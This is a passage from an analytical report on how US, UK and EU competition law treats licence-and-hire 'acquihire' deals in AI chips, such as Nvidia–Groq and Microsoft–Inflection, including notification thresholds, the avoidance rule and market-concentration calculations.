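| Nvidia and Poolside | Licence and hiring: no. New shares: yes, if they carry votes | Yes, $1 billion for the shares alone | Possibly, for the shares |

AMD bought Taalas outright, but it may not have needed to notify the American agencies. The law exempts purchases of foreign companies with few sales and assets in the United States, and Taalas, a young company in Toronto, may have qualified. AMD said it needed regulatory approvals, but some or all of these could have been Canadian.

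Nvidia's $1 billion investment in Poolside is well above the HSR filing threshold. An investor is exempt from filing if it takes no more than 10% of the voting shares and does not intend to influence the company. Nvidia's 7.7% stake is below that limit, but Nvidia is also licensing Poolside's main system and hiring most of the people who built it, so it might struggle to present itself as a passive investor. HSR filings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia made one.

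### Why the type of licence matters

An exclusive licence can amount to a sale. If only the licensee may make, use and sell a start-up's chip, and even the start-up may not, the licensee has nearly everything an owner would have. FTC staff therefore treat such a licence as an asset. In 2013 the FTC adopted a broader rule for drug companies, under which a licence counts as an asset if it transfers all the commercially significant rights to a patent, even if the patent's owner may still manufacture the drug for the licensee. A federal appeals court upheld that rule in 2015.

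The owner of a technology gives up much less with a non-exclusive licence than with an exclusive one. The FTC office that administers premerger notification has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, however much the buyer pays, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). Hiring a company's employees doesn't count as acquiring an asset either, even when they are its most important people.

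This approach makes sense for most licences but fits chip start-ups poorly, because their designs are worth much less to other licensees once the engineers have left. The law firm HSF Kramer accepts that a licence can be non-exclusive in name only, for example if the start-up dissolves after granting it. Adept came close to that, with perhaps four employees left, while Groq is further from it because it still runs a substantial cloud business.

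FTC staff do not count the team or a non-exclusive licence as an asset, so the Groq deal is not reportable just because Nvidia recorded it in its accounts as the acquisition of a business.

### The avoidance rule

If companies use an artificial arrangement to avoid notification, the agencies disregard it and apply the HSR Act to the substance of the deal (16 C.F.R. § 801.90). In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, the owner of 20 hardware stores sells them to one buyer through five contracts of $12 million each, completed on successive days. Each contract is below the $50 million threshold, but the agencies would treat all five as one sale.

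A case against two Japanese companies, Canon and Toshiba, shows how the agencies apply the rule. In early 2016 Toshiba needed to sell its medical equipment subsidiary before its financial year ended in March, which left no time for a merger review. Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and options to take over the subsidiary later. A company created for the purpose bought all the voting shares for $900 and held them until Canon had notified the agencies and obtained clearance. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the case.

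The FTC explained afterwards that it tests motive by asking whether the benefit the companies wanted came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's need for money may have been legitimate, but the arrangement met that need only by delaying the filing. A tax saving unrelated to the filing would have been an acceptable reason. By this test, a buyer that chose a licence to save tax or avoid a start-up's debts has a good defence, but one that chose it for speed has a weaker defence if it mainly saved the time a review would have taken.

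A company that intends to avoid review breaches the law only if the substance of its deal is reportable. An investor who deliberately buys slightly less than the threshold amount of shares does not breach it, because the purchase really is below the threshold.

HSF Kramer argues that the Groq deal is not a breach because it differs from earlier cases, in which someone else usually held shares for the real buyer. In 1988, for instance, Donald Trump agreed to pay $750,000 to settle a claim that an investment bank had bought shares on his behalf. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, Nvidia has no such agent and no arrangement to take over Groq later. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal disagree and argue that Nvidia has effectively acquired Groq, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

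HSF Kramer has the better argument on the public facts. If neither a non-exclusive licence nor hiring is an acquisition of assets, doing both on the same day doesn't obviously create one. Private documents could change that if they showed a side promise by Groq not to license its designs to AMD, or a joint plan for Groq to stop developing chips, because either would suggest that the licence was exclusive in practice.

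The FTC's staff could also change their interpretation. They once held that special dividends, which a company can pay before a sale to reduce its price, could never be an avoidance device, but the FTC has since announced that they no longer take that view. A similar change for licences combined with hiring would affect future deals, but a court might think it unfair to fine companies that had relied on the old interpretation.

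### When a deal is illegal even without a duty to notify

Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers acquisitions of shares or assets. Courts don't have to follow the FTC staff's interpretation of "assets", and they have read the word broadly. In 1960 a federal court in New York applied it to a long exclusive licence to distribute films. No court appears to have decided whether a non-exclusive licence combined with hiring counts as an acquisition of assets.

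Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, expects the government to have difficulty because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company. That does make it harder to call the deal a merger, but Section 7 also covers purchases of part of a company's assets, where the seller may keep control.

The Sherman Act can apply even without an acquisition. It bans agreements that unreasonably restrict trade and the use of unfair means to gain or keep a monopoly. In a 1990 dispute between two software companies, a federal appeals court said that hiring could be unlawful if the employer wanted only to keep the staff from a competitor. It ruled for the employer, which had put the people to work. Nvidia could make the same defence, since it has a product in full production that uses Groq's technology.

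The government would still have to prove harm to competition, and Groq's small sales make the usual method hard to apply. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of all the companies' market shares. They presume harm if a merger in a concentrated market raises that total by more than 100 points. The increase is twice the product of the two merging companies' shares.

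The senators put Nvidia's share of high-end data-centre GPUs at roughly 90%. In 2025 Groq expected sales of about $500 million, less than 0.3% of Nvidia's revenue. Even if Groq's chips belong in the same market, its share would have been about 0.2%, and the deal would raise market concentration by 2 × 90 × 0.2, or 36 points. The presumption therefore wouldn't apply, and the government would have to show that Groq was likely to become a much stronger rival.

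OpenAI's behaviour may be the best public evidence of that. It was reportedly considering Groq's chips for some inference work, but the talks ended after Nvidia announced its deal, according to the senators' letter. OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia. An order from OpenAI could have changed Groq's prospects, as it did for Cerebras. But the talks might not have led to an order, and OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras shows that it still had an alternative to Nvidia.

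### Fines and unwinding

A company that fails to file a required notification can face fines of up to $53,088 a day, according to a WilmerHale article on Mondaq. If the Groq deal required a filing and closed on the day it was announced, 24 December 2025, the maximum fine by 5 December 2026 would be about $18 million. Nvidia was earning roughly that much every hour in the quarter before its annual report. Such a fine would do little to deter a company that expected to gain billions from a quick deal, although a public finding that it had evaded review might harm it more in later investigations.

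Breaching Section 7 can be much more serious, because a court can order the buyer to undo the acquisition. In 2012 St. Luke's, a hospital group in Idaho, bought a doctors' practice in a deal too small to require notification. The FTC sued in 2013, a court ordered St. Luke's to give up the practice, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2015. Like a chip start-up, a doctors' practice consists largely of people who work together, so the case shows that courts are willing to unwind acquisitions of teams.

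Separating Groq's team from Nvidia would be harder. A court could cancel the licence or release engineers from contract terms that discourage them from leaving, but it couldn't make them work for Groq again or forget what they had learned at Nvidia. Groq has reportedly paid most of the fee to its shareholders and no longer develops chips, so it would need new money and a new plan to take the engineers back. Cancelling the licence could also force Nvidia to withdraw the Groq 3 LPX, leaving customers with one fewer product.

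A court could instead require Nvidia to license its improvements to rivals, or to tell the agencies about future deals. These remedies might help competition without recreating the old Groq, but someone would have to supervise Nvidia for years.

### Investigations so far

The FTC opened an investigation into Microsoft's deal with Inflection in June 2024 and an informal inquiry into Amazon's deal with Adept the next month. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI. Neither agency appears to have announced a result in any of these cases. FTC staff warned in a January 2025 report that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could help large technology companies keep their dominance.

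On 15 January 2026, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador described the danger of acquihires as "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". In *Keynote Address* (2026), he argued that the risk was greater when contracts made it hard for staff to leave, and urged the agencies to look past a deal's formal structure. The next day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies were using these deals to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* reports that Ferguson said no single rule would fit every deal but that the FTC might publish guidance.

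On 4 February Warren, Blumenthal and a third Democratic senator, Ron Wyden, asked both agencies to block or reverse any of these deals that broke the law. According to their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Scale AI cut 200 jobs within weeks after Meta paid over $14 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive in 2025. Google, Scale's largest customer, and many others cut ties with it because they regarded it as part of a competitor. Customers can therefore see a start-up as much less independent even while its founders and investors still own most of it.

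In their March letter, Warren and Blumenthal asked Nvidia why it had not simply bought Groq, how much of the workforce it was hiring, and whether other companies could still license the designs. They wanted answers by 3 April. Nvidia does not appear to have published a reply.

Officials became more critical that month. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that conduct apparently aimed at avoiding review was a "red flag", Godoy reported. The FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acquihires appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). Proving that purpose for a particular deal would satisfy the avoidance rule's motive test, but the FTC would also have to show that the deal was reportable in substance.

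The Justice Department began investigating the Groq deal soon after its announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, Reuters reported on 9 September 2026, citing the New York Times. The department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal, according to the same report. Nvidia responded that Groq's story showed the American system encouraging innovation, rewarding founders and helping consumers. In that response, Nvidia defended the outcome but did not explain why it chose a licence.

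Neither agency appears to have sued over a licence-and-hire deal by early December 2026. The lack of a case is only weak evidence that the deals are legal, because merger investigations can take more than a year and the law is uncertain. The Antitrust Division has also changed leaders several times. Gail Slater led it when the senators wrote in February, Assefi was in charge by mid-March, and Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward later took over direct oversight, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*.

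### Ways to change the rules

The FTC could change the notification rules, hold workshops or order companies to provide information for a study, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). The American Action Forum wants the study first, because overly detailed guidance could discourage useful deals. A study could settle some questions about motive, since the FTC can demand internal documents. But it would probably take years, and buyers could keep making these deals in the meantime.

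The most direct change would be to require a company to notify regulators when it pays a start-up a large licence fee and hires many of its staff. The FTC's rule for drug licences shows that it can adapt the definition of an asset to one industry. But a new law from Congress would be safer than another FTC rule, because a non-exclusive licence is less like a sale than the licences the drug rule covers, and a federal court has already struck down the FTC's 2025 changes to the notification form.

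Such a rule would also be hard to word. If it applied when at least half of the staff moved, it would cover Amazon's deal with Adept and Nvidia's with Groq, but not Google's deals with Character.AI, where about 23% moved, and Windsurf, where about 16% did. Counting only founders and researchers would probably catch more of the important deals, but companies would argue about who was a researcher.

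Critics object that such a duty would burden ordinary hiring. A fee threshold of $133.9 million would exclude nearly all of it, because employers rarely pay a company that much when they recruit its staff. Chip companies are a partial exception because they often sign large patent licences with each other and also recruit each other's staff. A rule would therefore need to cover only hiring that was part of the same deal as the licence.

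The effect on workers is a more serious objection. If staff had to wait for the agencies' approval, engineers who wanted to leave a failing start-up might be stuck there for months, and the start-up might run out of money before approval came. This would be inconsistent with the FTC's own efforts, which Proskauer describes, against contracts that stop people from changing jobs. Applying the waiting period only to the licence and the fee would leave individuals free to resign. But a buyer could then hire the team immediately and lose interest in paying for the licence, leaving investors and remaining staff with nothing.

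The agencies could treat the licence, the job offers, any investment and any promise not to sue as parts of one deal. This would make it harder to hide a purchase by splitting it up. Alone, it would change little, because the combined deal would still need to include an acquisition of shares or assets. The accounting test that Nvidia applied to Groq could fill that gap. Under that test, a package would count as an acquisition if it included both technology and an organised team able to develop it. Companies already apply the test for their accounts, so it would add little work, although some would probably arrange deals to fail it.

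**Reporting after closing.** A rule could instead require companies to report such deals within, say, 30 days of closing. This would interfere least with workers, because nobody would have to wait to change jobs. It would also do the least to prevent harm, because most of the team would already have moved. The Justice Department noticed the $17 billion Groq deal without a report, but it might well miss a $200 million deal for a little-known start-up.

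Defenders of these deals also argue that any new rule would make it harder for founders and investors to sell. Meador (2026), in *Antitrust for Digital Markets*, replies that they can list a company's shares or sell to someone other than the market leader. Cerebras did the first and Taalas the second, but Untether couldn't even raise more money. A rule could include a quick exemption for start-ups that are running out of money and have found no buyer that raises fewer competition concerns.

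## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and others treat them

Competition authorities in Britain and Germany concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI was a merger, although Microsoft had only hired most of the staff and taken a non-exclusive licence. The European Commission took the same view, according to Noerr's *Aqui hire*. By contrast, staff at the American FTC count neither hiring nor a non-exclusive licence as buying an asset. None of the three European authorities stopped the deal. The British authority found no harm to competition, and the other two could not review the deal because Inflection did too little business in Europe.

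### When a team counts as an "enterprise"

Merger notification is voluntary in the United Kingdom, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a deal, even after it closes, if two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. The Enterprise Act 2002 defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so a buyer can acquire an enterprise without buying a company.

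A buyer that gets only "bare assets" has not acquired an enterprise, a distinction the UK Supreme Court explained in 2015 in a case about the bankrupt ferry operator SeaFrance. The CMA asks whether the buyer got more than it could have by buying equipment and hiring people separately, and whether the extra value arose because the seller had already combined them in its business. It also looks for some of the seller's activity continuing under the buyer ("economic continuity").

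In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a case involving an AI start-up, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wrote that "acquiring a team with relevant know-how – even without further assets" could be enough to give it jurisdiction. It reasoned that AI models and chatbots soon become obsolete unless people with the right expertise keep developing them, so the team is the core of the business.

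Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, and licensed all its technology for building models and chatbots. The team continued with its plans for consumer AI products at Microsoft. Microsoft agreed to lend some of the team back to Inflection temporarily to help its new staff. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters, but the CMA said it would have reached the same conclusion without that access.

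Microsoft objected that each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer. No offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and some people stayed or went elsewhere. The CMA replied that the core of the team had moved, whatever the terms of the contracts. It also noted that Microsoft made the offers only after Inflection and its shareholders had agreed not to sue over the hiring.

Microsoft also argued that it needed the licence only to protect the new employees from lawsuits, and that Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone. This argument is stronger, because Inflection did keep its chatbot, Pi. But the law applies even when only part of a business changes hands, and the CMA found that at least the development of consumer products had moved to Microsoft.

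### The size test and the reasons for clearance

Even when an enterprise changes hands, the CMA can act only if the deal is large enough. Inflection's British sales were too low for the turnover test, so the CMA used a second test. This requires the two businesses together to supply at least 25% of some category of goods or services in the UK, and the deal to increase that share. The CMA measured the share by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, excluding visits through apps.

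Microsoft's share was between 60% and 70%, of which Pi contributed no more than 5%. Most of the total probably came from OpenAI's ChatGPT, which the CMA counted as Microsoft's because Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI. If the CMA had counted only Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, the share might not have reached 25%, and the CMA would then have needed another measure.

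The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because it did not expect Inflection to put much pressure on its competitors. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was roughly as capable as many others and specialised in emotionally supportive conversation, but it had struggled to gain and keep users. Competitors told the CMA that they did not see Pi's emotional intelligence as a serious threat, and the CMA thought they could easily copy its features if users came to value them. Inflection had only begun to offer its models to businesses, and none of the potential customers who responded named a feature that made those models more attractive than established products.

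The CMA examined Inflection's development plans as well as its user numbers. A start-up with few sales can therefore still matter in a British review if customers or competitors take its next product seriously. Groq's deal with Nvidia would have been harder to clear than Inflection's, because OpenAI was reportedly considering Groq's chips at the time.

The decision is a weak precedent. It followed a first-phase review, in which the CMA needs only to believe that a merger may have taken place. Microsoft had little reason to appeal against a decision that cleared it, so no court had the opportunity to test the CMA's view of what counts as an enterprise.

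### What the British test would mean for chip deals

Nvidia's deal with Groq fits the CMA's description of an enterprise well because most of the staff reportedly moved and Nvidia carried on with their chip designs. Poolside's founders stayed behind, but this would probably make little difference because Nvidia offered jobs to nearly the whole technical team.

A team can be an enterprise without a licence, but only if it enables some of the old business to continue. AMD's hiring of Untether AI's engineers is less likely to qualify, because AMD wanted them to work on its own products.

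The size test has become easier to meet since the Inflection decision. Since January 2025, the CMA can also review a deal if one company supplies at least 33% of a category in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some connection with the country. The two no longer need to sell the same thing. Nvidia could meet the share and turnover thresholds on its own, so the CMA's power to review its deals would depend mainly on what the start-up did in the UK.

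The deadline is a tighter limit. The CMA normally has four months from when a deal completes, or from when the important facts become public, if later. If the December announcement of the Groq deal gave enough detail, this period would have ended in late April 2026 unless the CMA extended it.

### Europe's gap for start-ups with few sales

Companies must notify the European Commission of a merger only if at least two of them each have an EU turnover of more than €250 million, or more than €100 million under an alternative test. National laws mostly use turnover too. The purchase of a start-up that has spent years developing a chip but has little revenue can therefore escape review, however much the buyer pays.

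From 2021 the Commission tried to fill this gap with Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets national authorities refer deals to it. It encouraged them to refer deals they had no power to review themselves. In 2022, after such a referral, it prohibited Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, from acquiring Grail, a developer of cancer tests with no sales in Europe.

On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not encourage or accept merger referrals from national authorities that lacked jurisdiction under their own laws. Seven national authorities had already asked the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*. On 18 September the Commission announced that it would not take a decision on the deal. Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Hiring Of Inflection AI Staff Does Not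 Meet EU Merger Thresholds* (2024) reported that the deal did not meet the EU's thresholds. It fell short because Inflection's business was too small, not because Microsoft had hired a team instead of buying a company.

The Dutch competition authority, ACM, said that the court had prevented it from having the deal assessed. It feared that Microsoft was removing an innovative newcomer and leaving consumers with less choice, and it asked for a new power to review such cases, as PYMNTS's *ACM* reports. The CMA had cleared the deal two weeks before the Commission withdrew, so ACM might well have found no harm. But its complaint about the rules still applies to start-ups that are more serious competitors than Inflection was.

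### Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai

Some countries already had a way around the Illumina judgment. Italy, Denmark, Ireland and Sweden, among others, allow their authorities to call in deals below the usual thresholds. Italy's authority can do this for up to six months after closing if it sees a concrete risk to competition and the companies meet certain size conditions. Calling in a deal brings it within the country's jurisdiction, so the Commission argues that the country can still refer it.

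Italy's competition authority called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides the work of AI models among a customer's GPUs, and referred it to the European Commission even though the deal met neither the EU's merger thresholds nor Italy's. Run:ai's revenue was negligible, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. The Commission accepted the case on 31 October 2024, less than two months after the Illumina judgment.

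The Commission cleared the purchase without conditions that December. One risk was that Nvidia would make its GPUs work badly with competing software, but the Commission concluded that the deal raised no competition concerns.

Nvidia nevertheless sued the Commission on 10 January 2025, asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision to accept the referral. It argued that the Commission had misinterpreted Article 22 and breached the Illumina judgment, according to the notice on EUR-Lex. Weil's *Catch me if you can* says this was the first referral the Commission had accepted since that judgment. Unlike the countries that referred Illumina's purchase, which had no power over it, Italy had a call-in power and had used it.

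Nvidia already had approval for its purchase, so winning the case would mainly help it in future deals. Foo (2025), in *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court for probing AI startup Run:ai*, reported that a ruling in Nvidia's favour could further limit the Commission's power over small deals. Italy could still review a purchase itself after such a ruling. But national authorities have fewer resources than the Commission, and Nvidia might then face separate reviews in several countries.

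### Germany's test of deal value

Germany's merger test is based on price as well as sales. Its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany, even when the target has very little revenue. Austria has a similar test with a threshold of €200 million.

After the Commission withdrew from the Inflection case, the Bundeskartellamt examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders. It concluded in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) that hiring almost all of Inflection's staff, together with the agreements on technology and financing, was in effect a takeover. Its president, Andreas Mundt, described acquihires as "transferring the competitive potential of a target company to the buyer".

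The deal was worth more than €400 million, but Pi had too few users in Germany for Inflection's operations there to count as substantial. The Bundeskartellamt therefore closed the case in November 2024 without examining whether the deal harmed competition. Brazil's competition authority also opened an investigation into the deal, according to LexBlog.

Both the CMA and the Bundeskartellamt counted Pi's users, although Pi stayed with Inflection. This matters for Groq, which kept its cloud service and customers. If authorities treat a start-up's existing customers as part of what a buyer gets with the team, the buyer can't avoid a size test simply by leaving those customers with the start-up.

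The Groq, Enfabrica and Poolside deals were all priced far above €400 million, so whether they met Germany's test would depend on what each start-up did there. The payment for Untether's team was reportedly too small to meet it. A price test therefore suits the largest acquihires but misses cheap ones, including those of struggling start-ups whose designs could have threatened the buyer.

### Whether call-in powers make deals too unpredictable

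Companies complain that the Commission has over-reached by using Article 22 to examine deals below its thresholds. A buyer can check sales against a threshold before signing, but it can't know whether an authority will call in the deal, possibly after it has closed.

Foo reports that the Commission has replied that it needs the power to catch killer acquisitions. Catching them is a good reason to look beyond turnover, but it doesn't make the process more predictable.

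A price threshold is clearer than a call-in power but leaves some of the same uncertainty. The companies still have to judge whether the start-up's local operations are substantial, and in a licence-and-hire deal they may disagree with the authority about the price, for example over whether to include retention pay. This would not matter for Groq, but it could decide a case in which the licence fee was €350 million and the new employees were due another €100 million in shares.

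British law is also uncertain. Microsoft could hardly have predicted that the CMA would measure its size by a month of website visits and include another company's chatbot. But the CMA has a four-month limit, so a buyer knows fairly soon whether it faces an investigation.

The Commission approved more than 99% of the cases it reviewed over the past ten years, 95% of them without conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). For most buyers, the main drawback of a review is therefore delay. But the figures include many routine mergers and leave out deals that companies never attempted because they feared a review. A short deadline for calling in a deal and quick answers for buyers who ask in advance would address much of the companies' complaint without exempting start-ups with few sales.

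### New merger guidelines in the EU and changes in Britain

The European Commission announced new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, replacing those of 2004 and 2008. They apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), they include the Commission's first guidance on killer acquisitions and pay more attention to a merger's effects on innovation and investment. They also create an "innovation shield" for deals the Commission considers harmless that involve start-ups and research projects.

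The Commission's draft merger guidelines, published earlier in 2026, set out when a buyer of a small innovative company could use the "innovation shield". Wolters Kluwer's *The EU’s Draft Merger Guidelines and the “Innovation Shield”* describes the main conditions, though the Commission may have changed some of them in the final version.

| Where the two companies overlap | Condition for the shield in the draft |
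|---|---|
| Nowhere, including in research and closely related markets | None |
| One company's research project and the other's existing products | A market share of no more than 40%, and at least three other companies with comparable independent projects |
| Research projects at both companies | At least three other companies with comparable independent projects |
| General research capabilities | A combined share below 25%, both in the field of research and in the industry |

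The draft relaxed the second condition for companies buying start-ups, unless the buyer was the largest company in the market or a "gatekeeper", the EU's term for large digital platforms that must follow special rules. A deal like AMD's purchase of Taalas could benefit from this exception, because Nvidia is much larger than AMD in AI chips. Nvidia could not use the exception, and it would also fail the 40% test if the Commission defined the market as high-end data-centre GPUs.

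Nvidia would be more likely to face the draft's new "entrenchment" theory, which applies when a dominant company gains control of products, resources or capabilities in a way that makes it harder for others to enter the market or grow. The draft gave particular weight to scarce or strategically important assets. An experienced chip team could qualify, particularly if few other people can develop the same kind of processor. The draft also extended merger analysis to labour markets, which could allow the Commission to ask whether a deal leaves specialist engineers with too few possible employers.

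The Wolters Kluwer article warns that strict treatment of gatekeepers could reduce competition, because they often enter each other's markets. The same could happen in AI chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all gatekeepers that design their own accelerators. If one of them bought a chip start-up to improve those designs, it might meet the ordinary conditions for the shield, but it could not rely on the exception for smaller competitors.

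The guidelines affect only how the Commission judges a merger once it has a case. The turnover thresholds are in the Merger Regulation, and the Commission can't change them through guidelines. It can therefore still review a licence-and-hire deal for a start-up with few European sales only if a country with the power to review the deal refers it. Nvidia's lawsuit over Run:ai concerns this kind of referral.

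The 2025 changes gave Britain's CMA more power over purchases by large companies, but the government has since consulted on making the CMA's tests more predictable, including the one based on shares of supply. Limiting the measures the CMA can use would give buyers more certainty, but it could also make it harder to review a deal such as Microsoft's with Inflection, where the start-up had users but hardly any sales.

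## Whether the deals have made the AI chip industry more concentrated

The acquihires of 2025 and 2026 have hardly changed any company's share of AI chip sales, because the start-ups involved sold so little. Groq had perhaps 0.2% of the market when it made its deal with Nvidia. The deals may still have left the industry more concentrated than it would have been without them, depending on how much the start-ups would have grown and who took them over. Engineers who join Nvidia add to its lead, while those who join AMD may reduce it.

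### Which chips belong in the same market

Two chips compete only if customers would accept either one. Someone training a large model needs thousands of chips that exchange results quickly, and few designs can do that. Many more can handle inference, which means running a finished model. In a letter to Nvidia published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, Warren and Blumenthal describe inference as more competitive than training. However, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that Nvidia's dominance was spreading into inference. Sales figures can't show how dominant Nvidia is in inference, because the same GPU can be used for both training and inference.

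Enfabrica designed networking chips, which carry data between accelerators and form a separate market, so Nvidia's deal with it did not affect shares of accelerator sales. Nvidia earned about $20 billion from data-centre networking in the nine months to October 2025, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip sales.

Makers of cameras, cars and factory machines need small, cheap chips that use little power. They can't use a data-centre chip that draws about 1,000 watts instead, so Nvidia's share of data-centre chips is a poor guide to the competition Hailo faced.

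China is becoming a separate market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, to gain most from the move away from Nvidia and AMD. Worldwide figures therefore include some chips that few buyers outside China would consider.

### Nvidia's share by different measures

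The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Nvidia had sold about half of them, but its chips provided over 66% of the computing capacity because they were more powerful than average. Google came second, mainly with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it mostly used in its own data centres. Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller shares.

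In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales by dividing their revenue by likely prices. For TPUs, it relies largely on statements by Broadcom, the chip company that supplies them to Google. It then compares each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU from 2022. Epoch AI says most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. It tracks only the largest designers, so its figures leave out Groq and Cerebras. Peak speed is also a weak measure of inference performance, which often depends more on memory.

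Other published shares range from about 70%, in Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), to about 90%, in 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026). Much of the gap probably comes from what each source counts. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* show how large this effect can be, implying the following shares for July to September 2024:

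| What one counts | Nvidia | Google and Amazon | AMD | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 47% | 41% | 6% | 5% |
| Computing capacity | 61% | 23% | 12% | 3% |
| Money spent on chips | 80% | 9% | 5% | 6% |
| Money spent, without Google's and Amazon's own chips | 88% | – | 6% | 7% |

Google and Amazon have a large share of chips but a small share of spending because they pay much less per chip. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000, while Google paid Broadcom between $2,700 and $6,000 for each TPU. Google keeps the profit that a GPU buyer would pay Nvidia. Leaving out in-house chips made sense in 2024, when Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs, but it makes less sense now that Google sells them to other companies.

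AMD is growing quickly from a low base. Its data-centre revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion in the latest quarter that 虎嗅网 reports, which was about 7% of Nvidia's revenue in a comparable quarter. AMD's figure includes ordinary server processors as well as AI chips.

### The concentration index

Economists call the American agencies' measure of concentration, the sum of squared market shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI):

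*HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

Four companies with 25% each give an index of 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring makes large companies count for much more than small ones. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Nvidia's 66% share of computing capacity alone contributes 4,356 points. The four rows of the table give totals from about 3,200 to 7,800, so the industry was already highly concentrated by every measure in the table before the deals with Enfabrica and Groq.

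If a company with share *a* buys one with share *b*, the index rises by

*(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.*

When a company with 85% of a market buys one with 0.1%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rises by 2 × 85 × 0.1, or 17 points. The US merger guidelines presume harm only when the increase is more than 100 points, even if the merged company has more than 30% of the market.

A buyer with 85% of the market would add 100 points by acquiring a company with a share of about 0.6%. If Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026 was 85% of the market, a start-up would need sales of about $3 billion a year to have that share. Cerebras, the most successful of the three start-ups founded in 2016, expects sales of less than $1 billion in 2026 and would add only about 32 points, so Nvidia could buy it without triggering the presumption. The required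 sales also rise as the market grows, so the test becomes less sensitive to start-ups in a boom.

Licence-and-hire deals may not show up in measures of concentration based on market share, because the start-up keeps its customers. Groq, for example, kept its cloud sales, so no recorded market share moved to the buyer.

### Measuring competition that has not happened yet

A test of future competition would have to estimate how likely the start-up was to grow without the deal and how large it might have become. Suppose it had a one-in-ten chance of taking 10% of the market from a leader with 85%. If it succeeded, the two firms' combined contribution to the index would fall from 7,225 to 5,725. A deal that removes this chance therefore keeps the index 150 points higher on average, nearly nine times the increase calculated from current shares.

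This calculation depends heavily on the assumed chance of success. If that chance is one in twenty, the average effect is 75 points, below the threshold. The effect is zero if the start-up was about to close, and small if another company would have won the same customers. Authorities would therefore need evidence such as working chips, repeat orders, enough money for the next tape-out and the buyer's own forecasts.

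Looking at deals one at a time can hide their combined effect. If a market leader took over five start-ups that each had an independent 10% chance of becoming a serious rival, it would remove a 41% chance of facing at least one new rival.

The 2023 guidelines let the agencies challenge the purchase of a company that might have entered a concentrated market. The agencies must show a reasonable probability that it would have entered, and that its entry would probably have brought real benefits to competition. Groq was already selling chips and cloud access, so the agencies would more naturally argue that it was a small competitor about to grow. Either argument requires them to forecast what the company would have done, and its past sales are little help in predicting that.

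### The deals by type of buyer

The main chip deals of 2025 and 2026 had four kinds of buyer. The last column gives the most likely effect on competition.

| Buyer | Start-ups | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, the market leader | Enfabrica, Groq | Removed independent suppliers that might have helped customers avoid Nvidia |
| AMD, its main challenger in GPUs | Untether AI (team only), Taalas | Strengthened a rival to Nvidia, but with one fewer independent designer after Taalas |
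| Makers of chips for devices | Kinara (NXP), Hailo (Microchip) | Fewer independents, but little immediate loss of choice |
| Other start-ups | SqueezeBits (Rebellions), NeuReality (Unconventional AI) | Slightly stronger challengers |

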